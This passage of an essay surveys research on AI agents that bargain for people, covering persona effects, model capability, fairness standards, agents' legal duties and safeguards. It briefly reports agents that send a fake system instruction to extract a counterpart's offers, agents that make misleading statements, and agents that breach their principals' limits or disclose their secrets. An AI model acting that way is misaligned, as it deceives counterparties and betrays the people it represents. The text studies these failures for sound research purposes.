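One participant wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read all the interviews and classified participants by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was $0.95, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

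Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The table adds rough 95% ranges to its estimates, calculated from the published p-values.

| Effect on price | Estimate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive instructions, as seller, after accounting for asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
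| Aggressive instructions, as buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The ranges overlap a great deal. Aggressive instructions could have saved a buyer $3.30 an item, which is more than the estimated benefit of Opus. So the data show that the model mattered, but not that it mattered more than style. The evidence on style is weaker because each participant chose one style and kept it in all four markets, so Anthropic had to compare different people selling different things.

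The $0.95 accounts for the asking price, so it leaves out anything aggressive people gained by asking for more, which is a large part of bargaining hard. But they may equally have owned more valuable things, in which case the $6 was not a gain from bargaining. The safest conclusion is that an aggressive manner added little, if anything, to the effect of the asking price.

### Why style mattered less than in the simulations

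One obvious difference is that Project Deal's instructions to negotiate hard were much milder than Noh and Chang's disagreeable persona, which was cynical and stretched the truth. These milder instructions did not stop items from selling. By the same rough method, aggressive instructions changed an item's chance of selling by between −8 and +18 percentage points, and about a third of all items sold. That range excludes a drop like the one in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment, where even a disagreeable prompt without hostile words more than halved agreement.

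Other buyers could explain this as well as the mild wording does. When two agents in a laboratory fail to agree, both get nothing, but a seller in a market can turn to the next buyer. Anthropic counted items sold, not failed negotiations, so aggressive sellers may have reached more impasses before selling. Competition could also reduce price differences, because a seller with several bidders for a ruby gets a good price whatever its tone, and a buyer who lowballs may lose the item to someone else.

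The participants were colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice, which could have made the aggressive agents hold back. But if disagreeable agents exploit friendly ones, as they did in Noh and Chang's money game, hard bargainers should have done well in a market with many friendly agents. The lack of a visible advantage is therefore a little surprising, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

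Newer models may also take on a style without letting it affect their prices. One participant, Rowan, asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the persona had a large effect on the conversation but no obvious effect on the haggling. The agent begged for a bike "with two wheels and a dream" and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. It then offered $55 for the folding bike, which the seller had priced at around $75, and they split the difference at $65.

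Project Deal shows that limited statistical power is a problem, but it cannot otherwise separate these explanations. Every participant was a colleague, every agent was in a market with others, and nobody received an extreme persona. Anthropic could have checked whether aggressive instructions worked better on Haiku than on Opus, but does not report doing so. A follow-up could assign the instructions at random, as Project Deal did with the models, so that each person's agent bargained hard in one market and gently in another.

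Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the prompts people wrote did affect how their agents performed. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, results in that experiment varied more between agents with human-written prompts than between people negotiating for themselves.

### What a more capable model does better

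Opus and Haiku come from the same company, and a more capable model may not win against another company's model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. More capable models made fewer bad deals. The least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the most capable group never did.

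Ability predicted less reliably who got the larger share. When both sides ran on the same model, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus on OpenAI's models, 50% on Google's and 70% on Alibaba's Qwen. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model took more. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. The price advantage in Project Deal may therefore result partly from comparing two models from one family.

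The same experiment also shows that instructions can matter a great deal. Each prompt stated how patient the agent was, meaning how much of its payoff it would keep if agreement took another round. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced. A principal can make its agent hold out longer by telling it to act as if delay reduces its payoff less than it really does. Unlike a request for a tougher manner, this instruction changes how the agent values delay. Both sides knew the stated patience, however, so part of the effect may come from opponents who gave way to an agent they expected to wait.

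Bargaining ability may not be a single skill either. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), fifteen agents took turns asking others for something and holding on to what they had. Success at asking barely correlated with success at holding out (.14), although fifteen agents are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of two agents that stood out as better at asking. A principal who picks a model because it sells well may therefore not get one that resists pressure well.

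### Personas on newer models

Personas affect some newer models more than others. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) found that, in a coding task, a librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had virtually no effect on GPT-5.5. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gave bargaining agents emotions instead of personality traits and also found that the size of the effect depended on the model.

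Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence on how newer models respond to the users they represent, in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They ran 11,200 negotiations on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with the same model on both sides. In some, a simulated user discussed the negotiation with its agent before and during the bargaining, while in others the agent had only a written description of what the user wanted. An active user raised the agent's payoff by 13.7% on average, and agents with users generally made more ambitious opening offers. A user who took part only in the discussion beforehand raised the payoff by 7.0%, and one who sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you" did not raise it.

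The gain was 35.8% in haggling over a price and 25.9% in dividing $100, but close to zero in two games where the players could trade several goods. It also varied between models: Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 19.0%, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance. Haiku 4.5 was one of the two models in Project Deal, so the weak effect of style there is unlikely to be only the result of newer models ignoring their users. Agents with users also made misleading or unsupported statements to the other side at roughly twice the usual rate, and these had no relation to what the agents earned.

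No published experiment seems to have assigned personality traits to bargaining agents on models released in the second half of 2026. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a game about contracts and investment, but told each agent only to maximise its principal's profit. In the main experiment, both models correctly answered every question testing whether they understood the payoffs. Researchers running a persona experiment on such models would be less likely to mistake confusion for willingness to concede, which was a real risk with GPT-4o-mini.

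Such an experiment could also instruct agents to be firm without being hostile. The hard bargainer in the trust study by Sarker and colleagues rejects packages that barely beat its minimum and ignores pressure, but still prefers a tolerable deal to no deal.

### People bargaining with an agent

People may treat an agent differently from another person, whatever the agent's personality. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could then reject that and make a final offer. Each rejection cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the value of the second player's by 60%.

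Two purely selfish players would immediately agree on 84 points for the first player and 16 for the second. In the third round, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two rejections. In the second round, the second player would have to offer 60, since 60 × 0.6 is also 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16, so the first player needs to offer only 16 at the start.

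People offered other people 41.7 points on average and offered GPT-5.4 38.2. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people, but in only 9 of 130 to GPT-5.4. They accepted offers below 50 about as often from people (85.3%) as from GPT-5.4 (86.0%), which nearly always offered 40.

In a third group, the agent's earnings could determine a participant's pay. People did not offer the agent significantly more, but they accepted 97.6% of its offers below 50. Fu and colleagues attribute this to concern for whoever might benefit. That may be right, but the participants heard only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some could have accepted to protect their own pay. Each group also had just 26 people, each making several decisions, so the tests that treat every decision as independent overstate the certainty of the result.

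GPT-5.4 had no persona, and it bargained rather like an agreeable agent with a sense of fairness. It rejected nearly a fifth of offers below 50 points, but its counteroffers gave the person 58 or 59 points on average. Points in the second round were multiplied by 0.4, so keeping 42 was worth only 16.8. In 40 of 41 cases, GPT-5.4 would have earned more by accepting the offer it had just refused. It may have rejected those offers because they were unfair, or it may have miscalculated how much delay would reduce its payoff.

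The experiment shows that people take slightly more from an agent than from a person. Fu and colleagues did not vary the agent's personality, so it remains unknown whether people would take still more from an agent told to be kind.

### Agents and people in the same task

Language-model agents can earn as much as people while bargaining in a way that would be riskier against a different opponent. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Language models and statistical agents then played from the same starting positions. With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved about 62%.

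People mostly offered one-for-one chip trades. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other agents usually accepted. Since each group contained only one kind of player, a GPT-4o agent that gave away too much could recover its losses from equally generous partners. It would be less able to do so against the statistical agents, which asked for more than they gave and achieved up to 80% of the possible gains. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in ordinary language, gives another reason not to rank people and agents by one number, because people did much better than the models in one role of its bargaining game and considerably worse in the other.

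Giving agents human-like personalities does not make them bargain like humans either. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared 248 human refund disputes, which they also used in their 2026 study, with 250 simulated disputes on each of four models. They again matched the agents' mix of traits to the people's. Agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of their disputes, while agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. Because the mix of personalities was the same on each model, this gap must come mainly from the models.

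All four models also expressed more anger than people did. By a rough calculation from the published scores, Claude expressed more than twice as much, even though its mix of tactics, such as citing facts or making threats, was the closest to people's. Anger varied more between human conversations than between simulated ones, so giving the agents personas with a human range of traits did not make their behaviour vary as much as people's. The human disputes were role-play, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, and people with real money at stake might behave differently from both the role-players and the models.

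### Simulated negotiations that end the same way

A simulation can also look realistic turn by turn and still produce unrealistic results. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated regulations, such as limits on banks' trading, for up to fifteen turns. An authority would decide anything they left unresolved. Across four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, 314 of 315 ordinary runs ended without agreement.

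Turning on the models' reasoning modes made some conversations look livelier but did not change how they ended. In a scenario about electricity shortages, DeepSeek agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs and never repeated a sequence of moves, but all fifteen runs failed. GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of every run, and all of their runs failed too. A researcher who judged realism by the variety of moves would have approved of DeepSeek and rejected GPT-5.2.

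The endings changed when each agent had to keep short private notes on what both sides had conceded and what remained open. With these notes, the agents reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs, nearly always through compromise. Andric does not consider this rate realistic either, since about a third of real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus. A ready-made summary of the concessions did not help, so the agents seem to have needed to write the notes themselves.

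The agents may have had little reason to settle, because they lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority. Andric replies that simple programs that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was the better choice. The study also has no human negotiations over the same scenarios for comparison.

Even so, the effect of the notes is a reason for caution about persona experiments, because a small change in procedure moved the agents from almost never agreeing to usually agreeing. In Keluskar and colleagues' baseline, GPT-4o agents without a persona agreed 37% of the time, whereas agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* agreed 98.9% of the time. An agreeable persona could nearly double the first rate but could raise the second by at most 1.1 percentage points. A persona's effect on deals may have the same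 direction in a real market as in a simulation, but the simulation is a poor predictor of its size.

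## Fairness when agents negotiate for people

When an agent talks a price up by $20, its principal gains $20 and the buyer loses $20. A bargaining style that serves one person well may therefore treat another unfairly. People also disagree about what makes a deal fair, even in a simple sale.

### One sale judged by six standards

A seller will accept no less than $100 for a bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than $200. Each has an agent negotiate the price, and the seller's agent runs on a much weaker model than the buyer's. The agents settle on $130, and both people are content.

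| Standard | Verdict on the $130 sale |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the surplus | Unfair: the seller gains $30 and the buyer $70 |
| Nash product | 0.21, against 0.25 at the midpoint of $150 |
| No waste | Fair, if price is the only term |
| Honest process | Depends on what the agents told each other |
| Equal quality of representation | Unfair |
| The parties' own sense of fairness | Fair |

An equal split as a standard of fairness takes the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum as given. Suppose the buyer will pay up to $200, and the owner would normally want at least $140 but will accept $100 because the rent is due tomorrow. The equal split then falls from $170 to $150. The buyer gains from the owner's hardship, and by this standard the lower price is still fair.

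The Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains, is highest at equal shares when price is the only term. Once other terms add value, a deal with unequal shares can have a higher Nash product than one with equal shares. Suppose the seller could deliver the bicycle at a cost of $5, and delivery is worth $25 to the buyer.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
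| $130, no delivery | $30 | $70 | 2,100 |
| $150, no delivery | $50 | $50 | 2,500 |
| $140, with delivery | $35 | $85 | 2,975 |

The Nash product is higher for delivery at $140 than for the even split at $150 without delivery, although the seller earns $15 less. Delivery at $165 would satisfy both standards, with $60 for each side. If delivery is possible, the $130 sale without it is wasteful, because both sides would do better with delivery at $140. If delivery is impossible, the $130 sale wastes nothing, but a sale at $199 wouldn't either.

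The price alone is not evidence that the process was honest. The buyer's agent may have falsely claimed that the buyer couldn't go above $160. A fair-minded seller's agent that believed this would propose $130, halfway between $100 and $160. An agent can also cheat without lying about its limit. MIT Sloan describes an agent in the negotiation competition that sent what looked like a system instruction, asking its counterpart to list three offers from its opening to its "best and final". The agent promised that it would not see the answers. A price won that way would be unfair by this standard even if it were $150.

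Equal representation doesn't guarantee equal shares. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers took 70% of the surplus on average when both sides ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, which for the bicycle means $130. The quality of representation also depends on how well an agent knows its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents after a chat of about five minutes each. The agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly.

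The two people's contentment is limited evidence that a deal was fair. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit or what a better agent would have got, and participants in Project Deal rated their deals about equally fair whichever model they had. Contentment is still some evidence, since the seller may care more about a quick sale than about another $20. It would be stronger evidence if the seller stayed content after learning that the buyer would have paid $200.

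### What an agent owes each side

The law already has rules for people who bargain on behalf of others. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) takes five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, and builds them into the tests of SovereignNegotiation-Bench. An agent must be loyal, which in these tests means never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit. It must also stay within its authority, keep the principal's secrets, make no false claims, and pursue available remedies.

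Nearly all of these duties protect the principal. The person on the other side has little protection beyond the ban on false claims, so an agent could take the entire surplus and still fulfill every duty on the list. That may be acceptable between two companies with good agents, but it is harder to accept when a landlord's agent takes all it can from hundreds of tenants, some of whom bargain for themselves and badly need a home.

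The agents Liu tested often failed their own principals too. The tests covered 18 kinds of dispute or sale, including refunds, medical bills and deposits. A simulated principal could approve or refuse the agent's requests, and sometimes tightened the limit partway through. Across 17 open models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The rate was 18% for the best model and 96% for the worst. Liu tested no proprietary models, so the best agents may do better.

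### Models that lean towards an even split

A developer could train its models to aim for fair deals whatever their principals want. One argument for this is that the same company's model often represents both sides, so making it better at taking money from a counterpart helps some of the company's customers at the expense of others. A customer who buys as often as they sell gains $20 from a hard agent in one deal and loses $20 to one in the next. Those gains and losses cancel out, but two hard agents also fail to reach some deals, which leaves everyone poorer, as in the earlier population example.

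An agent may also lose little by considering the other side. Colliander (2026) reports some results of Project Swap in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Half of the 201 employees' agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents came out ahead by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. But a book swap favours kindness, because people lose nothing by giving away a book they don't want, whereas in haggling over a price, any concession costs the principal money.

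One objection is that the principal never agreed to pay for fairness. A tenant who sends an agent to ask for a lower rent wants a lower rent, not a just settlement with the landlord. An agent that favours fairness will also lose to one that doesn't. It has to guess the other side's limit, so a counterpart can shift the "fair" price by lying, as the buyer with the $160 story did. The agent's idea of fairness may also be crude. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that some agents default to an even split because it "sounds fair". In Noh and Chang's goods game, halving every pile would waste a quarter of the possible gains.

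An agent can lean towards fairness without giving way, however. Suppose the seller's agent proposes $150 and accepts $130 only 70% of the time. The buyer gains a certain $50 by paying $150, while offering $130 yields an average of 0.7 × $70 = $49, so paying $150 is slightly better. For the seller, each offer of $130 is now worth an average of 0.7 × $30 = $21, instead of the $30 from always accepting. The seller still earns at least as much overall if about 31% or more of the buyers who would have offered $130 offer $150 instead.

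They will respond only if they expect the refusals, but nobody knows how one person's agent will behave. A developer is better placed because it can give millions of agents the same policy and publish it. This is the strongest argument for building a standard of fairness into the model instead of leaving it to each principal. However, the arithmetic assumes that the agent knows the buyer's limit. In practice, the agent would refuse some poor offers from buyers who could not pay more.

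Honesty is easier to justify than even splits. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents' misleading or unsupported statements were unrelated to what they earned, so banning such statements would probably cost principals little. An even split costs the principal money whenever a better deal was available. Even splits are easiest to defend between two private people with similar stakes, and hardest to defend when a tenant's agent faces a large landlord.

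### Limits that a persona cannot change

If a prompt contains both a price limit and an instruction to be accommodating, the agent has to weigh one against the other. Software outside the model can avoid this conflict by checking every acceptance against the limit and blocking any that break it.

Liu tested a guard that checked binding steps, using one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The guard removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. But the share of negotiations that ended in a good result with no breach did not rise significantly, because the guard didn't read messages and the agent kept revealing secrets. A checklist of duties in the prompt made no significant difference. A stricter set of instructions, from the benchmark in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, reduced breaches but cut the deal rate from 59% to 26%.

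The guard also needs the current limit. When principals tightened their limits partway through, 13% of later agreements across all the models met the old limit but not the new one.

Training is another way to make agents keep to their limits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that training a model directly on economic outcomes makes it treat a price floor as a fixed rule of its environment rather than a suggestion in a prompt. An agent trained this way should propose fewer deals that the software check has to block. But training doesn't guarantee compliance, so it seems better as an addition to the check than as a replacement.

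Either method prevents only the worst deals. The $130 sale was well above the owner's $100 limit, so neither method would have stopped it. The owner would have needed a higher target or a better agent to avoid it.

### A friendly manner with firm limits

If a separate mechanism enforces an agent's bargaining limit, the agent can be pleasant without conceding past that limit. Warm agents closed more deals in the MIT competition, but it is still uncertain how much their warmth contributed.

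Therapist 2.0, the competition's warm but hard-bargaining agent, asked sympathetic questions and then used the answers to get a better price. This design has a drawback for people on the other side, who would at least be on their guard with a rude agent. A friendly but firm agent is fair to them only if its sympathy doesn't mislead them about whose interests it serves. It could, for example, state at the start that it works for the seller.

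### Keeping a principal's secrets

An agent can respect the limit set by the person it represents and still weaken that person's bargaining position by revealing it. In one of Liu's test disputes, an internet company offered a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165, but added that the customer would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The company paid $145.

Liu measured the loss from disclosing a limit using a simple rule-based agent. When the agent kept its limit private, it averaged 70% of the best gain available. When it added one sentence stating its limit and changed nothing else, its gain fell to zero. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the disclosed limit and then hold firm. Agents running on language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. Even so, 16 of the 17 models stated the limit to the other side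 more often than they broke it.

An agent may reveal its limit even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) studies how this can happen through the pattern of an agent's offers. Suppose a seller asks for $160, then $140, $130 and $125. Each reduction is half the size of the last, so a buyer could guess that the seller's limit is about $120. The paper's remedy is to add random variation to the offers while keeping each one within the limit. This makes the limit harder to infer, though it may also make the agent's concessions look erratic.

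In one condition of *Who Should Know What?*, a trusted verifier confirms to the agents that some price would profit both of them, but keeps their exact limits hidden. This could prevent needless impasses, but an agent might also concede more readily once told that a deal is possible.

### An intermediary that hears both sides

Two sides who reveal nothing cannot find the trades that would help them both. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tests an intermediary that hears both sides' secrets and must not use them against either. The intermediary does not act for either side alone, and it enters only after the two sides have made a deal.

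A buyer who needs a web address for next week's product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to charge more. Revealing the deadline is much safer once they have a deal that neither can lose. The seller, who also wanted to close quickly but didn't want to look eager, can then say so.

In January 2026, 344 people in the United States negotiated in pairs by text chat over a fictional web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake, and a small-business owner wanted it. Each participant earned $3 and a bonus of up to $3, which depended on how good the final agreement was for them, not on beating their partner. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions. In the control condition, the pair's own agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and drafted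 a new agreement, which replaced the first only if both accepted it.

Both people accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, and only one accepted it in another nine. The participants then rated the result on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Control | With intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
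| Agreement clear and workable | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The new agreements kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs, so people found their deals fairer although the division of the money had hardly changed. The intermediary added other terms, such as the payment date, help with the transfer and written assurances. All 75 proposals contained such terms, compared with 12 of the pairs' original agreements. By the standards above, the intermediary may have reduced waste, but it would not have changed the bicycle's $130 price.

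The study did not score the agreements by their value to each side, so the evidence that they improved comes only from acceptances and ratings. Some of the rise in satisfaction may come from the interview, which the control group did not have. The study shows that people will accept an intermediary's proposals, but it does not show that the intermediary can keep a secret from a determined opponent. A new clause can itself reveal information. For example, a promise to complete the transfer within a week suggests that someone is in a hurry, which does no harm after the price is fixed but could matter if the two negotiate again.

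### Proof that a seller followed its rule

A company could promise that its agent will leave customers a fair share, and then prove that the agent kept the promise. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models when such proof would help. Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of what the product is worth, and the buyer's agent demands at least a share *σ*. The two agents estimate the product's value separately, as *m*ˢ for the seller's agent and *m*ᴮ for the buyer's. The seller asks for (1 − *η*)*m*ˢ and the buyer's agent pays at most (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ, so they trade only if:

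(1 − *η*)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ

Suppose both sides think the buyer's fair share is 20% of a used car's value. If the seller's agent values the car at $10,000, it asks for $8,000. If the buyer's agent values it at $9,000, it pays at most $7,200. No sale takes place, even though they agree about what is fair. Proof that the seller followed its rule doesn't help, because they disagree about how much the car is worth.

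Xie therefore separates proof of the rule from evidence about value. Evidence of what the seller's agent knew, such as a good inspection report, can justify a high price. Proof that the agent followed its rule can show that the price was not based on how much the seller thinks this buyer can be made to pay. Each is useful only when it addresses what the buyer doubts.

When the doubt is about the rule, proof can make both sides less defensive. In Xie's numerical example, a product is worth 1 or 3, and the buyer's principal chooses whether the agent should demand at least 5% or at least 25% of the value. Without proof, the seller prices opportunistically and the buyer demands 25%. Proof leads the seller to restrain its pricing and the buyer to demand only 5%. This raises the seller's payoff from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof, so the seller would pay up to about 0.24 for it.

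The buyer's half of this result is fragile because the buyer relaxes only if the cost of running the stricter policy, including good deals lost through excessive caution, falls in a narrow band. A rough calculation from Xie's figures puts the band at about 0.220 to 0.228, and Xie sets the cost at 0.223. The buyer demands 25% with or without proof if the cost is below the band, and always settles for 5% if it is above. The seller's shift to restraint doesn't depend on this cost, but it does depend on the assumption that proof raises the credible part of the seller's restraint from 20% to 100%. The example shows that proof could soften both sides, but finding out how often it would requires an experiment.

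Sellers may not offer proof even when it would be worth having, because they pay for it while buyers get part of the benefit by no longer having to investigate. Xie also finds that sellers can offer too much proof when it mainly helps them justify high prices.

### Knowing which model represents whom

The fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest that people can't notice when an agent represents them poorly, and if so, somebody has to tell them. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of consumer deals, found that agents on some models got much better deals for their users than agents on others, and that some agents overspent or made unreasonable deals.

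Telling principals which model represents them seems clearly useful, since they can then pay for a better one or set a firmer target. Telling the other side is riskier, because a buyer's agent that is told it faces Haiku might open lower and wait longer. Disclosure to both sides could therefore widen the gap it was meant to correct, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A model's name is also a poor guide to how well it bargains. Even Qwen's most capable model bargained badly as a seller. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points out that an organisation that upgrades its model without retesting could unknowingly change how its agents negotiate. A principal would learn more from a model's measured results in standard negotiations than from its name. According to Colliander, the researchers behind Project Swap note that US stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers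 and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need an equivalent certificate, as well as a test of whether they have understood their client.

Certification would not make good agents affordable. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition study, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give skilled representation to people who have never been able to afford it. But the gap in bargaining power could grow if the best agents go mainly to those with the most money, according to Colliander's account.

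### Agents already at work

Large companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes the usual safeguards around procurement agents as approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off. Its experiment deliberately left these out to test how the models bargain without them. Unguarded agents, including most of those in persona experiments, may therefore reach worse deals than the ones companies actually sign.

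Shoppers are getting agents too. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) interviews Zach Shefska, the head of CarEdge, whose tools collect written quotes from car dealers, compare fees and negotiate prices. Dealers negotiate every day, while most customers do so only once every few years, so an agent could narrow the gap in experience. Shefska thinks dealers may reasonably check that an agent has its user's permission, but should not refuse to deal with it because the customer has become better at negotiating. CarEdge has an obvious interest in that view, but a dealer who gives a written price to a person and withholds it from that person's agent denies the customer representation, which is a problem under the fifth standard in the table.

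Consumer advocates worry about the opposite case, in which the agent helps the seller. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, published in October 2026, calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of using data about a person to set the price that person sees. An agent that knows its user's budget, habits and deadlines has the data a seller would want for this.

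Earlier experiments show that personalised prices are hard to judge by a single standard. Xie cites Dubé and Misra's estimate that such prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best uniform price. Consumers' total gain fell by 23%, but more than 60% of consumers got a lower price, so most could be content with a system that left consumers as a group worse off.

Colliander relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how its agents should handle these conflicts. The company asked how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Its agents might haggle over goods, settle customer-service disputes or ask for a better salary. According to a person close to the company, one idea is for users to sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules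 it must follow. Anthropic is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", and how often it should check with its principal. The company declined to comment to the newspaper.

A signed document would settle some hard cases, such as whether the bicycle's owner wanted a quick sale more than a good price, but not what the buyer's agent owed the owner. How often an agent should check in with the person it represents involves a trade-off. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results from an agent that negotiated for them.

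### Contracts and duties in law

In the United States, an agent's deal can bind its user. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, software can form contracts on its user's behalf. The software is not a legal entity, so it can't be liable or enter a contract in its own name. An owner whose agent accepts $130 has therefore probably sold the bicycle, even if the price was that low only because the agent had an agreeable persona.

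It is less clear who owes the principal the duties in Liu's list, since software cannot owe legal duties. The company that provides the agent is the natural candidate. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes a disagreement among legal scholars about whether that could work. Khan and Pozen argue that a company cannot be loyal to its users when it must also be loyal to its shareholders, and that calling it a fiduciary may mainly delay stronger regulation. Tuch replies that the law often handles people with duties to more than one party, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a firm's duties with those of its managers. Khan and Pozen's objection seems most serious for a company that earns money from sellers while its agent shops for buyers.
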